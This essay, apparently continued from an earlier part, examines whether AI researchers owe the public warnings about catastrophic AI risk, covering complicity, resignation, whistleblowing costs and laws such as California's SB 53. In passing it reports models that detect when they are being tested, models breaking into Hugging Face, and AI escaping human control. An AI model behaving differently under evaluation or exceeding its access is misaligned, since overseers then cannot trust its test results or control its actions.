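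There is some reason to favour people who want to know about the asteroid. Someone told against his wishes loses his peace of mind, which may be a great loss, but he can still choose what to do with his month, whereas someone who would have wanted to know and wasn't told can't make that choice. Astronomers can't take back an announcement, however, while they can always make one later. That is a good reason to spend a few days checking the orbit, though hardly a reason to say nothing for the whole month.

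Governments could also ask people in advance whether they would want to hear about an unstoppable asteroid. The survey would frighten few people if it were taken before anyone had found one. If 80% said yes, officials would have something a little like consent, though the other 20% would still have grounds to complain about being told.

A patient's reaction also affects far fewer people than a whole population's would. If half the world stopped working the day after the announcement, shops would run out of food and hospitals would run out of nurses, and people who wanted an ordinary last month couldn't have one. This is the best version of Sommer's worry about social costs, and medical practice offers no answer to it. In his dissertation on the asteroid threat, Sommer (2004) rightly complained that analysts often treat uncertain costs as if they didn't exist. But the worry applies mostly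 to short deadlines. If a danger is decades away, or as uncertain as superintelligence, most people will keep working because they will still need their wages.

### Saying no when it changes nothing

Unlike an asteroid impact, a catastrophe caused by AI would result from people's decisions, so a researcher might speak out to protest a wrong as well as to inform the public.

*Self-Respect and Protest* (Boxill 1976) begins with a dispute from around 1900 between the Black American leaders Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois. Washington thought that someone who could do nothing about a wrong should stay silent and wait for an opportunity, because protest would only be a servile appeal for sympathy. Du Bois replied that people who never openly expressed their outrage would eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they worked against injustice in other ways. Boxill sides with Du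 Bois, arguing that besides any hope of ending the injustice, people have reason to protest in order to show that they respect themselves and to know that they do.

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, first published in 1979, Hill (1991) considers protest that is risky, won't move the perpetrators and may do other people as much harm as good. Some people still feel that they can't stand silently by. Hill thinks such protest can be commendable because of the values it expresses, whatever its results. Silence can also express attitudes, such as indifference to the victims.

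These arguments apply only partly to AI researchers. Boxill wrote about people whose society treated them as inferior and gave them reason to doubt their own worth. Nobody treats a well-paid researcher at a frontier company that way. She can object on her own behalf, since the race endangers her too, but her self-respect is hardly at stake in the same way.

A closer comparison might be the 2003 London march against the invasion of Iraq, which about 1.5 million people joined and which did not stop the war. The British government had justified the war partly as a way to protect British people. Parry (2023), in *What's the Point of Protest?*, argues that marchers who chanted "Not in My Name" were refusing to let the government use them as a justification, and that this was worth doing even if it changed nothing. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.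 Anyone who thinks the race to build it is reckless could similarly refuse to be used as a justification for that race.

The philosopher Tena Thau disagrees with Parry in LSE's *What's the Point of Protest?* (2023). Thau thinks people join boycotts because boycotts work, and that if we somehow knew a boycott had no chance of making a difference, joining it would no longer seem morally valuable. Thau writes that any integrity the marchers against the Iraq war kept "means nothing next to" the more than 300,000 people the war killed.

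Thau is surely right that nobody's integrity is worth 300,000 lives. But if a protest really can't save anyone, the same people will die whether or not the protester speaks, so she doesn't have to weigh her integrity against their lives. She is only deciding whether to object before they die, and even a minor consideration could settle that if speaking has few drawbacks. Thau also worries that people with clear consciences will stop trying to end the harm. This worry is more serious for AI, where hardly anyone can be sure that trying is pointless.

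Whether any of this amounts to a duty is a separate question. Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, asks why a victim may hit an attacker who is certain to overpower her anyway. On the usual principles of self-defence, she may hurt him only if that can avert the attack. Some philosophers answer that she is successfully defending something else, such as her honour or dignity. Flanigan objects, among other things, that people can't lose their dignity, so it is unclear what she would be defending it from. On Flanigan's account, she is protesting rather than defending anything, and a protest has to fit the wrong, as gratitude fits a kindness, but doesn't have to prevent the wrong.

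Flanigan places a fitting response somewhere between what is merely permitted and what is required. For example, we ought in some sense to praise people who deserve it, but we have no duty to. On Flanigan's reading, Boxill goes further and thinks protest is required. Flanigan allows that people who protest on someone else's behalf can fail in a duty by doing too little, whereas victims can excuse themselves.

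Even if people owe it to themselves to resist, they may not have to do so openly. Dixon discusses Carol Hay's view that oppressed people can meet the minimum requirement by resisting inwardly, and objects that this lets them go along with their oppressors' false beliefs. If Hay is right, a researcher could meet a duty of this kind without publishing anything.

Protest is also an awkward basis for a public warning. Flanigan thinks that protest must be directed at those responsible and that "shouting into the void" doesn't count. This suits an open letter to a company's board better than a message to the public. Telling people they are doomed also frightens mostly people who have done nothing wrong, whereas a victim who scratches her attacker hurts the person who is wronging her. Protest can explain why a researcher should condemn the race, but she needs something like the public's right to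 know to justify frightening them.

### Caring about clean hands

The sceptics Hill describes suspect that people who protest in hopeless cases just want to be, or appear, morally "pure". Bernard Williams examined a similar charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), this time against people who refuse to do something terrible even though refusing leads to a worse outcome. Their critics accuse them of being possessive about their own virtue.

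Williams thinks the charge is fair only if the person is motivated by concern for his self-image. Acting generously is different from acting to keep seeing oneself as generous. He contrasts a man who acts out of his great love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself "as a great Tristan".

One astronomer might announce the asteroid because people would want to know about it, and another because she couldn't bear to be someone who kept quiet. They could use the same words, and Williams warns that it isn't easy to tell which motive is at work, even in oneself. One clue is that the first astronomer wouldn't mind if a space agency made the announcement without naming her. She would also think hard about how people would take it. Williams adds that a large personal sacrifice may be evidence against the second motive, but people can be vain about their sacrifices too.

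Silence can be as self-indulgent as disclosure. Williams describes a utilitarian who cares less about other people than about "himself caring about other people". An official who hides news of the asteroid may likewise enjoy being strong enough to bear it when the public supposedly couldn't.

The charge threatens Boxill's argument more than it threatens the right to know, because someone who protests to know that she respects herself is thinking partly about herself. For people whose society has taught them to doubt their worth, this is a serious need, not vanity. But a need to confirm her self-respect would be a poor reason for a researcher to frighten the public. A speaker's motive affects what we should think of her more than whether people should hear her. Listeners have the same month to use whether the astronomer who announces an asteroid is vain or kind.

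### Leaving a record

In the Warsaw ghetto, the historian Emanuel Ringelblum and his colleagues gathered documents on the life and murder of Poland's Jews and buried them in metal boxes and milk cans. The Nazis killed Ringelblum and nearly all the others. Survivors helped recover much of the archive after the war. Historians still rely on it, so it was worth making even though it couldn't save most of the people who made it.

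This reason disappears in the asteroid case, because total extinction would leave nobody to read such a record. But a catastrophe that nobody can avert might still leave survivors. A SpaceNews report on a workshop about asteroid impacts describes extinction as generally a two-step process, in which one disaster kills most of a species and a series of local ones kills the rest. Participants considered shelters for communities of more than 500 people. If people survived an AI catastrophe, they would want to know who had seen it coming and what the companies had known, partly to avoid building the same thing again.

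A record doesn't have to be public. Boisjoly's memo about the shuttle's seals was private, and he could still give it to the Rogers Commission after the explosion. A researcher could write down what she knows, date it and leave it with a lawyer. If she publishes it instead, her company can't lose it, its managers can't claim later that nobody told them, and people can check who was wrong and why if the catastrophe never comes. But one careful document can do most of this, and the thousandth adds little. So the value of a record gives any particular researcher a fairly weak reason to warn the public and no reason to exaggerate.

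### What a researcher certain of failure would owe

Suppose a researcher were certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and that nobody could stop it. She would still have a strong duty not to lie about it, so she should not help her company reassure people. If someone asked her directly, she should answer, as a doctor should answer a patient who asks whether he is dying. If people hadn't heard and had years left to plan, she probably ought to tell them without being asked, but this duty would be weaker, and a large enough harm to her or to them could outweigh it. Condemning the companies as well would be admirable, but it would be hard to show that she wronged anyone by not doing so.

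No AI researcher can be as certain of a catastrophe as astronomers who have calculated an orbit, because she is predicting what a technology that doesn't exist yet will do and what people could do about it. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that people could still prevent the catastrophe, she shouldn't tell them it is inevitable, and her warning might help. In the earlier invented example, an average warning saved an expected 96,000 lives. With only a 1% chance that prevention is possible at all, it would still save an expected 960.

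## Complicity and the choice to stay, leave or speak

A researcher at a frontier AI company may be helping to build the thing she fears, unlike an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading towards the Earth. Michael Davis bases the duty to speak on this kind of involvement.

### Davis's complicity theory

In 1996 Davis argued that people must tell the public what they know when:

1. They learned it through their work for an organisation.
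2. They belong to the organisation voluntarily.
3. They believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
4. They believe that their work will contribute to the wrong if they don't reveal what they know.
5. They have good grounds for both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

Nothing on this list requires the disclosure to work. Suppose an accountant learns that his firm is using his figures to cheat pensioners. If he says publicly that the figures are false, he stops lending his work to the fraud, even if the pensioners never get their money back. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that, on this view, complicity is wrong in itself, whatever the wrongdoing leads to. This is how Davis avoids the paradox of failure.

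The first two conditions leave out many people who have contributed to AI. An academic may have invented a method that every company uses without belonging to any of those companies. Hinton no longer belongs to Google. If these people have a duty to warn, it must come from something else, such as having helped to create the danger.

Davis's third condition, which concerns serious wrongdoing, is harder to apply because a researcher may think her company is taking a terrible gamble in good faith. Hubinger says that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A surgeon can try a dangerous operation if the patient agrees to it, but nobody has asked the public whether it accepts a 10% chance of extinction. The Next Web reports that Coxon thinks private companies shouldn't make this decision alone, and good intentions don't answer that objection. But if the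 public would face an even larger risk without Anthropic, the company might be making the best choice available. Coxon and Hubinger could then agree about the danger while only Coxon meets the third condition.

The fourth condition raises a different problem. The fraud depends on the accountant's silence, so he can end his part in it by speaking. The AI race doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way. A pretraining researcher who warns the public and then returns to work is still making the models more capable. Davis worded the condition to cover people whose work would contribute either way, but it is unclear how speaking ends their part in the wrong. His reasoning fits very well when a company is using a researcher's test results to mislead a regulator. When the wrong is the race itself, his reasoning seems to support stopping the work more than speaking about it.

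### When silence makes someone complicit

In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, Donohue gives a newer account of complicity that doesn't require contributing to the wrongdoing. In one example, Benedict sits on the board of a corporation he knows is doing something seriously wrong. He says nothing to the other directors, regulators or the press. Speaking up might have changed nothing, and he doesn't intend to help the corporation do wrong. Donohue thinks he is complicit anyway, because people have duties concerning one another's moral deliberation, and as a board member he had a duty to object.

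Donohue draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who thinks we have a duty to object when people say things that are false, unwarranted or harmful. She holds that this duty doesn't depend on how likely others are to accept the objection. She compares it to the duty to be charitable, which requires people to give something but not to give to every cause. How much someone is obliged to object depends partly on their social position and on what other people are doing. So a junior engineer whose colleagues have already objected may have a weaker duty than a chief scientist who could object at little risk.

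People also express views through what they do. In another of Donohue's examples, Betsy drives Adam to a bank so that he can rob it. By driving, she treats the robbery as acceptable, even if she has tried to talk him out of it. She may express the same view even if she is only trying to keep Adam from getting hurt. The example is uncomfortable for safety researchers, who often join frontier companies to protect people. The public may reasonably take their presence as a sign that the AI race is acceptable, or at least under control. Researchers can correct that impression by saying what they think, though Donohue regards people who send mixed messages as a hard case.

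Donohue probably uses the word "complicity" too broadly. If Alex steals a wallet in front of Blanca and she says nothing, Donohue counts her as complicit in the theft. Many people would say she let the victim down but had no part in the crime. But if she had a duty to speak, it matters little whether we call her failure complicity.

A bigger difficulty is that Donohue leaves open how far these duties extend, so a researcher might think that objecting to her managers is enough. That would be reasonable if her managers were the ones who needed persuading, but at Anthropic many of them already share her fears. The people still making up their minds without knowing what insiders think are mostly voters and legislators, and she can reach them only by speaking publicly.

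### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Hinton's "normal excuse" for his life's work was that somebody else would have done it. People in many morally awkward jobs say the same, and the excuse is harder to refute than it looks. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, available in an authorised Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country didn't do the research, but correctly says that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

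Glover points out that a contract killer or a gas chamber guard could make the same excuse, since someone else can always be found to do such jobs. Hardly anyone would accept it from them. But if we judge acts by their consequences, as Glover does, it is hard to say what is wrong with the excuse.

Glover thinks the obvious reply, "What if everyone did that?", fails once we describe the scientist's situation fully. If every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, the same research would get done.

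Glover finds the side effects of refusing a more promising argument. The scientist could do something useful instead, which his replacement might not have done even if he hadn't taken the weapons job. If the scientist refuses on principle, he may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He also avoids the self-disgust of doing a job he thinks nobody should do, which could make it harder to behave well in the rest of his life. But Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

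Many AI researchers have other prospects, and companies pay them huge salaries because good researchers are scarce. A researcher who believes she is worth her salary can't easily also believe that her leaving would make little difference to the company. If her replacement would be a little slower or less inventive, her staying speeds up the AI race a little, even if the company could fill her post within a week.

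She might say that this contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers this excuse with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where each of the 100 villagers has a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. A week later, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so none of them noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) explains Glover's conclusion that each bandit's share of the harm is one whole lunch. Thousands of people build frontier models, and a thousandth of the harm from a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people would be 8 million deaths.

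In 1973, Bernard Williams gave a strong version of the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the colleague says that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will pursue the work with more zeal. By taking the job, George would support his family and slow the research down. Williams still thought it might be wrong to expect this of him, because his opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams argued that George can't be required to give up such a commitment whenever other people's plans make it useful to do so.

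Glover was unconvinced by a similar defence of another of Williams's characters, because he thought that people who refuse to do wrong themselves often leave others to suffer the consequences. That seems right if enough people would suffer. If George could save a city by taking the job, his integrity would be a poor reason to refuse. But the case for taking it then depends on whether the colleague is telling the truth about the other chemist, and George has an obvious interest in believing him.

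### A careful company at the front

Anthropic's staff often make George's argument on behalf of the whole company. *The Moral Problem of Worse Actors* describes its general form: someone ought not to do a thing, but a worse person will do it if she doesn't. It also warns that many bad actors could use the same reasoning. For AI, it goes:

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever Anthropic does.
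2. The world is safer with a careful company among the leaders.
3. Anthropic is careful, and will stay careful under pressure.
4. By competing at the front, Anthropic doesn't add more danger than it removes.
5. So Anthropic should stay at the front.

Premise 1 is partly a self-fulfilling prediction, because each company that races in the belief that the others will race gives them another reason to do so. Coxon told Axios that people sometimes seemed to show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. If OpenAI would accept such rules, Anthropic has less reason to fear being the only one to stop. But Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its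 best public one. The premise describes how the companies behave now, and could become false if they reached an agreement.

Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, gives one of the most candid defences of the later premises in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He supports premise 2 by listing things a careful company is well placed to do. It can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show the public when models behave alarmingly, set good examples for the industry and push for regulation. A company with weak models could do some of this, but less convincingly. Carlsmith distrusts versions of the argument in which Anthropic eventually does something that would cripple its business. This is a large concession, because stopping at the right moment is the most valuable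 thing a careful company could do.

Premise 3 is about how people will behave under pressure they haven't faced yet. Coxon worried that racing would eventually make Anthropic "skip steps in the oversight process". Carlsmith notes that some early investors seem to have believed Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, but the company now pushes it. He thinks Anthropic was sincerely reluctant to do so, since it had made sacrifices to avoid it, but the reluctance didn't last. The pressure has grown since he wrote. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

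For premise 4, Carlsmith imagines the current AI industry without Anthropic and feels worse about that version. He adds that one has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would do instead. Some might work for governments or non-profits, and others might make OpenAI's models more capable.

A small difference in risk could decide whether a careful company at the front helps. In the earlier invented example, a 5% chance of a slowdown, a 50% risk if the race continues and a 10% risk if it slows gave an overall risk of 48%. Suppose the company makes racing less dangerous but also makes it look more respectable, so that the chance of a slowdown falls to 2%. If the company cuts the risk from racing to 48%, the overall risk is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.48, or about 47.2%, and the company has helped. If it cuts the risk from racing only to 49%, the overall risk is about 48.2%, and everyone would have been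 slightly safer without it. Nobody can measure these probabilities to within a percentage point. Anthropic's staff may be right that the company helps, but they are relying on a judgement that outsiders can't check, and they have strong reasons to want it to be true.

### Why Coxon left and Carlsmith joined

Coxon had accepted a version of this argument. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and thought governments could step in if AI became too dangerous. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he believed was more open about safety. Then AI improved at mathematics faster than he had expected, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that his breaking point was the combination of pressure to win and models becoming harder to monitor. He said it was now "just a daily fact" that models detect when people are testing them, which makes their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how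 they will behave elsewhere.

According to Mint, before leaving he took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety role. He decided against the move because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He also talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who now works on AI safety, who told him that quitting was right.

Carlsmith agrees with Coxon about most of the danger. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, that no company has an adequate plan, and that the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify building it. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build it rest on the possibility that someone else will do it anyway.

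Carlsmith, a philosopher who has spent years writing about AI risk, went to Anthropic because he thought it might be where he could help most. The company trains Claude to follow a written account of how it should behave, and he thought he was unusually well suited to working on that account. He concedes that most of the danger probably comes from AIs that would disobey such a document, but he expects its contents to matter in ways people can't yet foresee. He also wanted to see firsthand how a company tries to align its models.

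Some people think anyone so worried about AI should campaign from outside for a halt. Carlsmith supports a global halt until people understand how to build superintelligence safely. But a halt mostly provides time for safety research, which someone still has to do, and he doesn't want to rely entirely on a halt happening. He also thinks insiders can help bring about restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

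He took the risk to his independence seriously. Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said that if he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He wrote the post partly because he worried that people would take his move as an endorsement. Given Donohue's account of what actions express, that was a good reason to write it.

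In the LessWrong comments on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader thought the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Others pressed him about money, and one asked why someone who might have to say that a model was unsafe should own shares that would lose value if he did. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would accept the shares for now, partly to donate the money and partly for his own freedom and his family. He was honest about the conflict, but it is still a reason to discount what he later concludes about Anthropic.

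Carlsmith's case is reasonable for someone with a rare skill, in a job that barely exists outside the companies. It is much weaker for a pretraining researcher, whose job is to make the models more capable. Even if Coxon is right that safety staff are complicit, it doesn't follow that they should leave. A doctor in a brutal prison helps it run smoothly, but he may still be right to stay if prisoners would die without him. If he stays, he has a stronger reason than an outsider to tell people what goes on there, because his presence may reassure them.

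### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, so they have more time to try voice. An AI researcher can combine these in four ways:

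| Course | Effect on the danger | Her complicity | Later influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Her work continues, and colleagues can't tell that she is worried | Unchanged, and greater if she had a duty to object | She keeps her access but may never use it |
| Stay and speak (Hubinger, Marks) | Her work continues, but the public gets a warning that is hard to dismiss | She still contributes, but doesn't help to hide the danger | She keeps her access as long as the company tolerates her |
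| Leave quietly | The company loses her work until it replaces her | She stops contributing, though the company keeps what she built | She loses her access but can speak later |
| Leave and speak (Coxon) | The company loses her work and the public gets a warning | She stops contributing and stops hiding the danger | She gains an audience, but her inside knowledge dates |

Staying silent is the worst option in this comparison unless the researcher is doing something very useful that she couldn't do if she spoke. For example, a safety researcher might have her managers' trust because she never embarrasses them, and use it to delay a dangerous release. But if she stays silent for this reason, she should be able to name something she has changed.

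Hirschman saw that people stay too long in an organisation because the more harm it might do, the more important it seems to have a decent person inside. A researcher who thinks Anthropic might cause human extinction can use this argument to justify staying almost indefinitely. Hirschman also noticed that officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War often became tame dissenters, whose colleagues listened politely, felt better for having heard the other side, and carried on as before. Anthropic could treat Hubinger and Marks the same way, and even gain a reputation for honesty from their posts.

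Still, employees can be very effective when they speak out without resigning. Newport found Hubinger's and Marks's replies more shocking than Coxon's resignation, since former employees had said such things before. Anthropic couldn't dismiss Hubinger, its head of alignment science, as a disgruntled ex-employee. He might have got more attention by resigning the same day, but Anthropic would have had to find someone else to lead that research. Coxon was new and worked on pretraining, so he gave up little influence over safety by leaving.

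Coxon also gained some influence outside the company, which is rare for someone who has worked at a company for four months. Mint reported the following month that the speaker of New York City Council had asked him to testify at a hearing on AI safety bills, which executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also due to attend.

Leaving quietly is difficult if people are paying attention. Mrinank Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had wanted to say goodbye before "a period of quiet". He posted his resignation letter on Twitter and then received invitations to podcasts and news programmes. If a less prominent researcher leaves without saying why, colleagues may assume she found a better job. She ends her own contribution but gives nobody else a reason to reconsider theirs. She also still faces the same danger as everyone else.

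### Joseph Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left quietly and spoke later. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that he worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, only because he feared Germany would build one first (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*). Miller (2005) quotes his reasoning that the Allies needed a bomb solely to make sure that the Germans didn't use theirs. This reasoning resembles the argument for a careful company, except that Rotblat wanted his side to have the weapon and never use it.

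In March 1944 Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Security officers had compiled a file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He easily showed that the accusation was false, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and the Manhattan Project went on to produce the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He had ended his own part in the work, but he couldn't use his departure to make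 his colleagues reconsider theirs.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Joseph Rotblat asks why other scientists who had joined the atomic bomb project out of fear of Germany didn't leave too. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan and put off the moral question until peace came. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about their work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

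After the war Rotblat moved into medical physics and began warning the public. He organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about the good and evil sides of nuclear energy, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from different countries discussed the danger of nuclear weapons. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. His silence in 1944 didn't ruin his later influence. But he had decades in which to speak, and a researcher who expects superintelligence within a few years can't count on having that long.

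Rotblat also had an advantage that AI researchers lack. His reason for building the bomb depended on a fact about Germany, so he could see when it no longer applied. Anthropic, however, will probably always have some rival that looks less careful, so staff who rely on the careful-company argument need to decide in advance what would make them stop. Carlsmith says only that Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race at some point. Holden Karnofsky, who also works there, has been more specific. Speaking for himself, he said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what stopping could achieve, such as whether it would lead to serious regulation or only to mockery. The unclear case is more likely, and in that case the decision again depends on whether anyone would listen.

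## What speaking out costs and how much can be demanded

Even if people would listen, a researcher who speaks out may lose money, her job or her friends. Most people think morality can demand only so much, so if she would lose enough, a warning she would otherwise have a duty to give becomes good but not required. Some AI researchers risk losing much more than others, and some of the best-known losses did not really result from speaking out.

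### What people have lost

Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, according to Axios. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by two non-profits that want stronger legal protection, cites self-reported pay data in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. At that rate, six months of equity would be worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000, and more if the company's value kept rising.

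But Coxon would have lost the shares by leaving even if he had said nothing publicly. Hubinger and Marks told the public much the same thing without resigning. Coxon's warning itself has mostly brought him criticism. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

People who expose wrongdoing face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison, as Boot (2022) notes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*. In a 2010 study of frauds at large American companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that 82% of the employees named as whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. The same year, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with 26 people who had helped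 the US government win fraud settlements from drug companies. Thirteen described stress-related health problems, and six described divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict.

Legal threats can be expensive even if nobody sues. Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, said that he and his parents had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. He also fell out with his grandfather, a director of the company.

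Studies of people in long legal fights probably make whistleblowing look worse than it usually is. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. A warning that reveals no secrets should usually be safer, because it gives the company little to sue over. However, none of this research covers AI researchers, and retaliation is hard to recognise from outside. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that hardly anyone can prove such a firing was retaliation,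 and that her colleagues will draw their own conclusions.

Some of those colleagues have more to lose than she did. Many AI researchers in the US hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job could also mean leaving the country.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later advised Coxon to quit, left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024. At the time, the company was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused stood to lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though his equity was worth nearly $2 million by Sayidali and colleagues' account, and he said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

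The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI soon released most former staff from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

So his refusal cost him nothing in the end, but he couldn't have known that it would turn out that way. Whether he went beyond his duty depends on what he could reasonably expect when he refused. OpenAI also wanted silence for life, so an employee who signed would lose the option of speaking later if she learned something alarming. That is a strong reason not to sign, even for someone with nothing to say yet. Still, few people would blame a parent who signed because most of the family's savings were at stake.

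### What became of *A Right to Warn*

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the most eminent AI researchers, endorsed it. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

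1. They won't forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. They will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
4. They won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

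Companies have moved furthest on agreements not to criticise them. OpenAI had already backed down on these when the letter appeared. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing such terms from its standard exit agreements and wouldn't enforce old ones against people with safety concerns.

Anonymous reporting now exists in part, mainly because legislators required it. SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report monthly and share reports with its directors and officers quarterly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if few people can use the channel. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, accepts anonymous reports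 from people professionally connected to AI companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Neither scheme includes the independent organisation requested in the letter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, one of the non-profits behind Gitau's analysis, partly fills this gap by letting insiders ask outside experts questions anonymously.

Open criticism has become more common, but it depends on managers' goodwill. Hubinger could agree in public that his employer's technology might kill everyone. A less valuable employee, or one at a less tolerant company, can't count on the same treatment. The request to protect people who publish confidential information has made the least progress, and American law offers them little protection.

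### The law in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Any employee can report a violation of it to the government. But the text passed by the California Legislature protects reports of dangers that break no law only if they come from "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also stem from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Escape from human control is one of the few ways the law lists that this could happen.

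The EU's general Whistleblowing Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, people who reported to the AI Office had to rely on its confidentiality, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. Many researchers in California must still rely on it because, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the Directive's protection from retaliation covers people whose contracts fall under EU law.

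The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still only a bill. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing for changes to the defence bill at the start of December. Grassley's bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before a new Congress begins in January 2027.

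| | SB 53 (California) | Whistleblowing Directive (EU) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, but only safety staff for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of the law | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
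| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to act | The company, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues able to act |
| Does it cover a general public warning? | Not explicitly | Only if the warning discloses a violation and meets the conditions | No |

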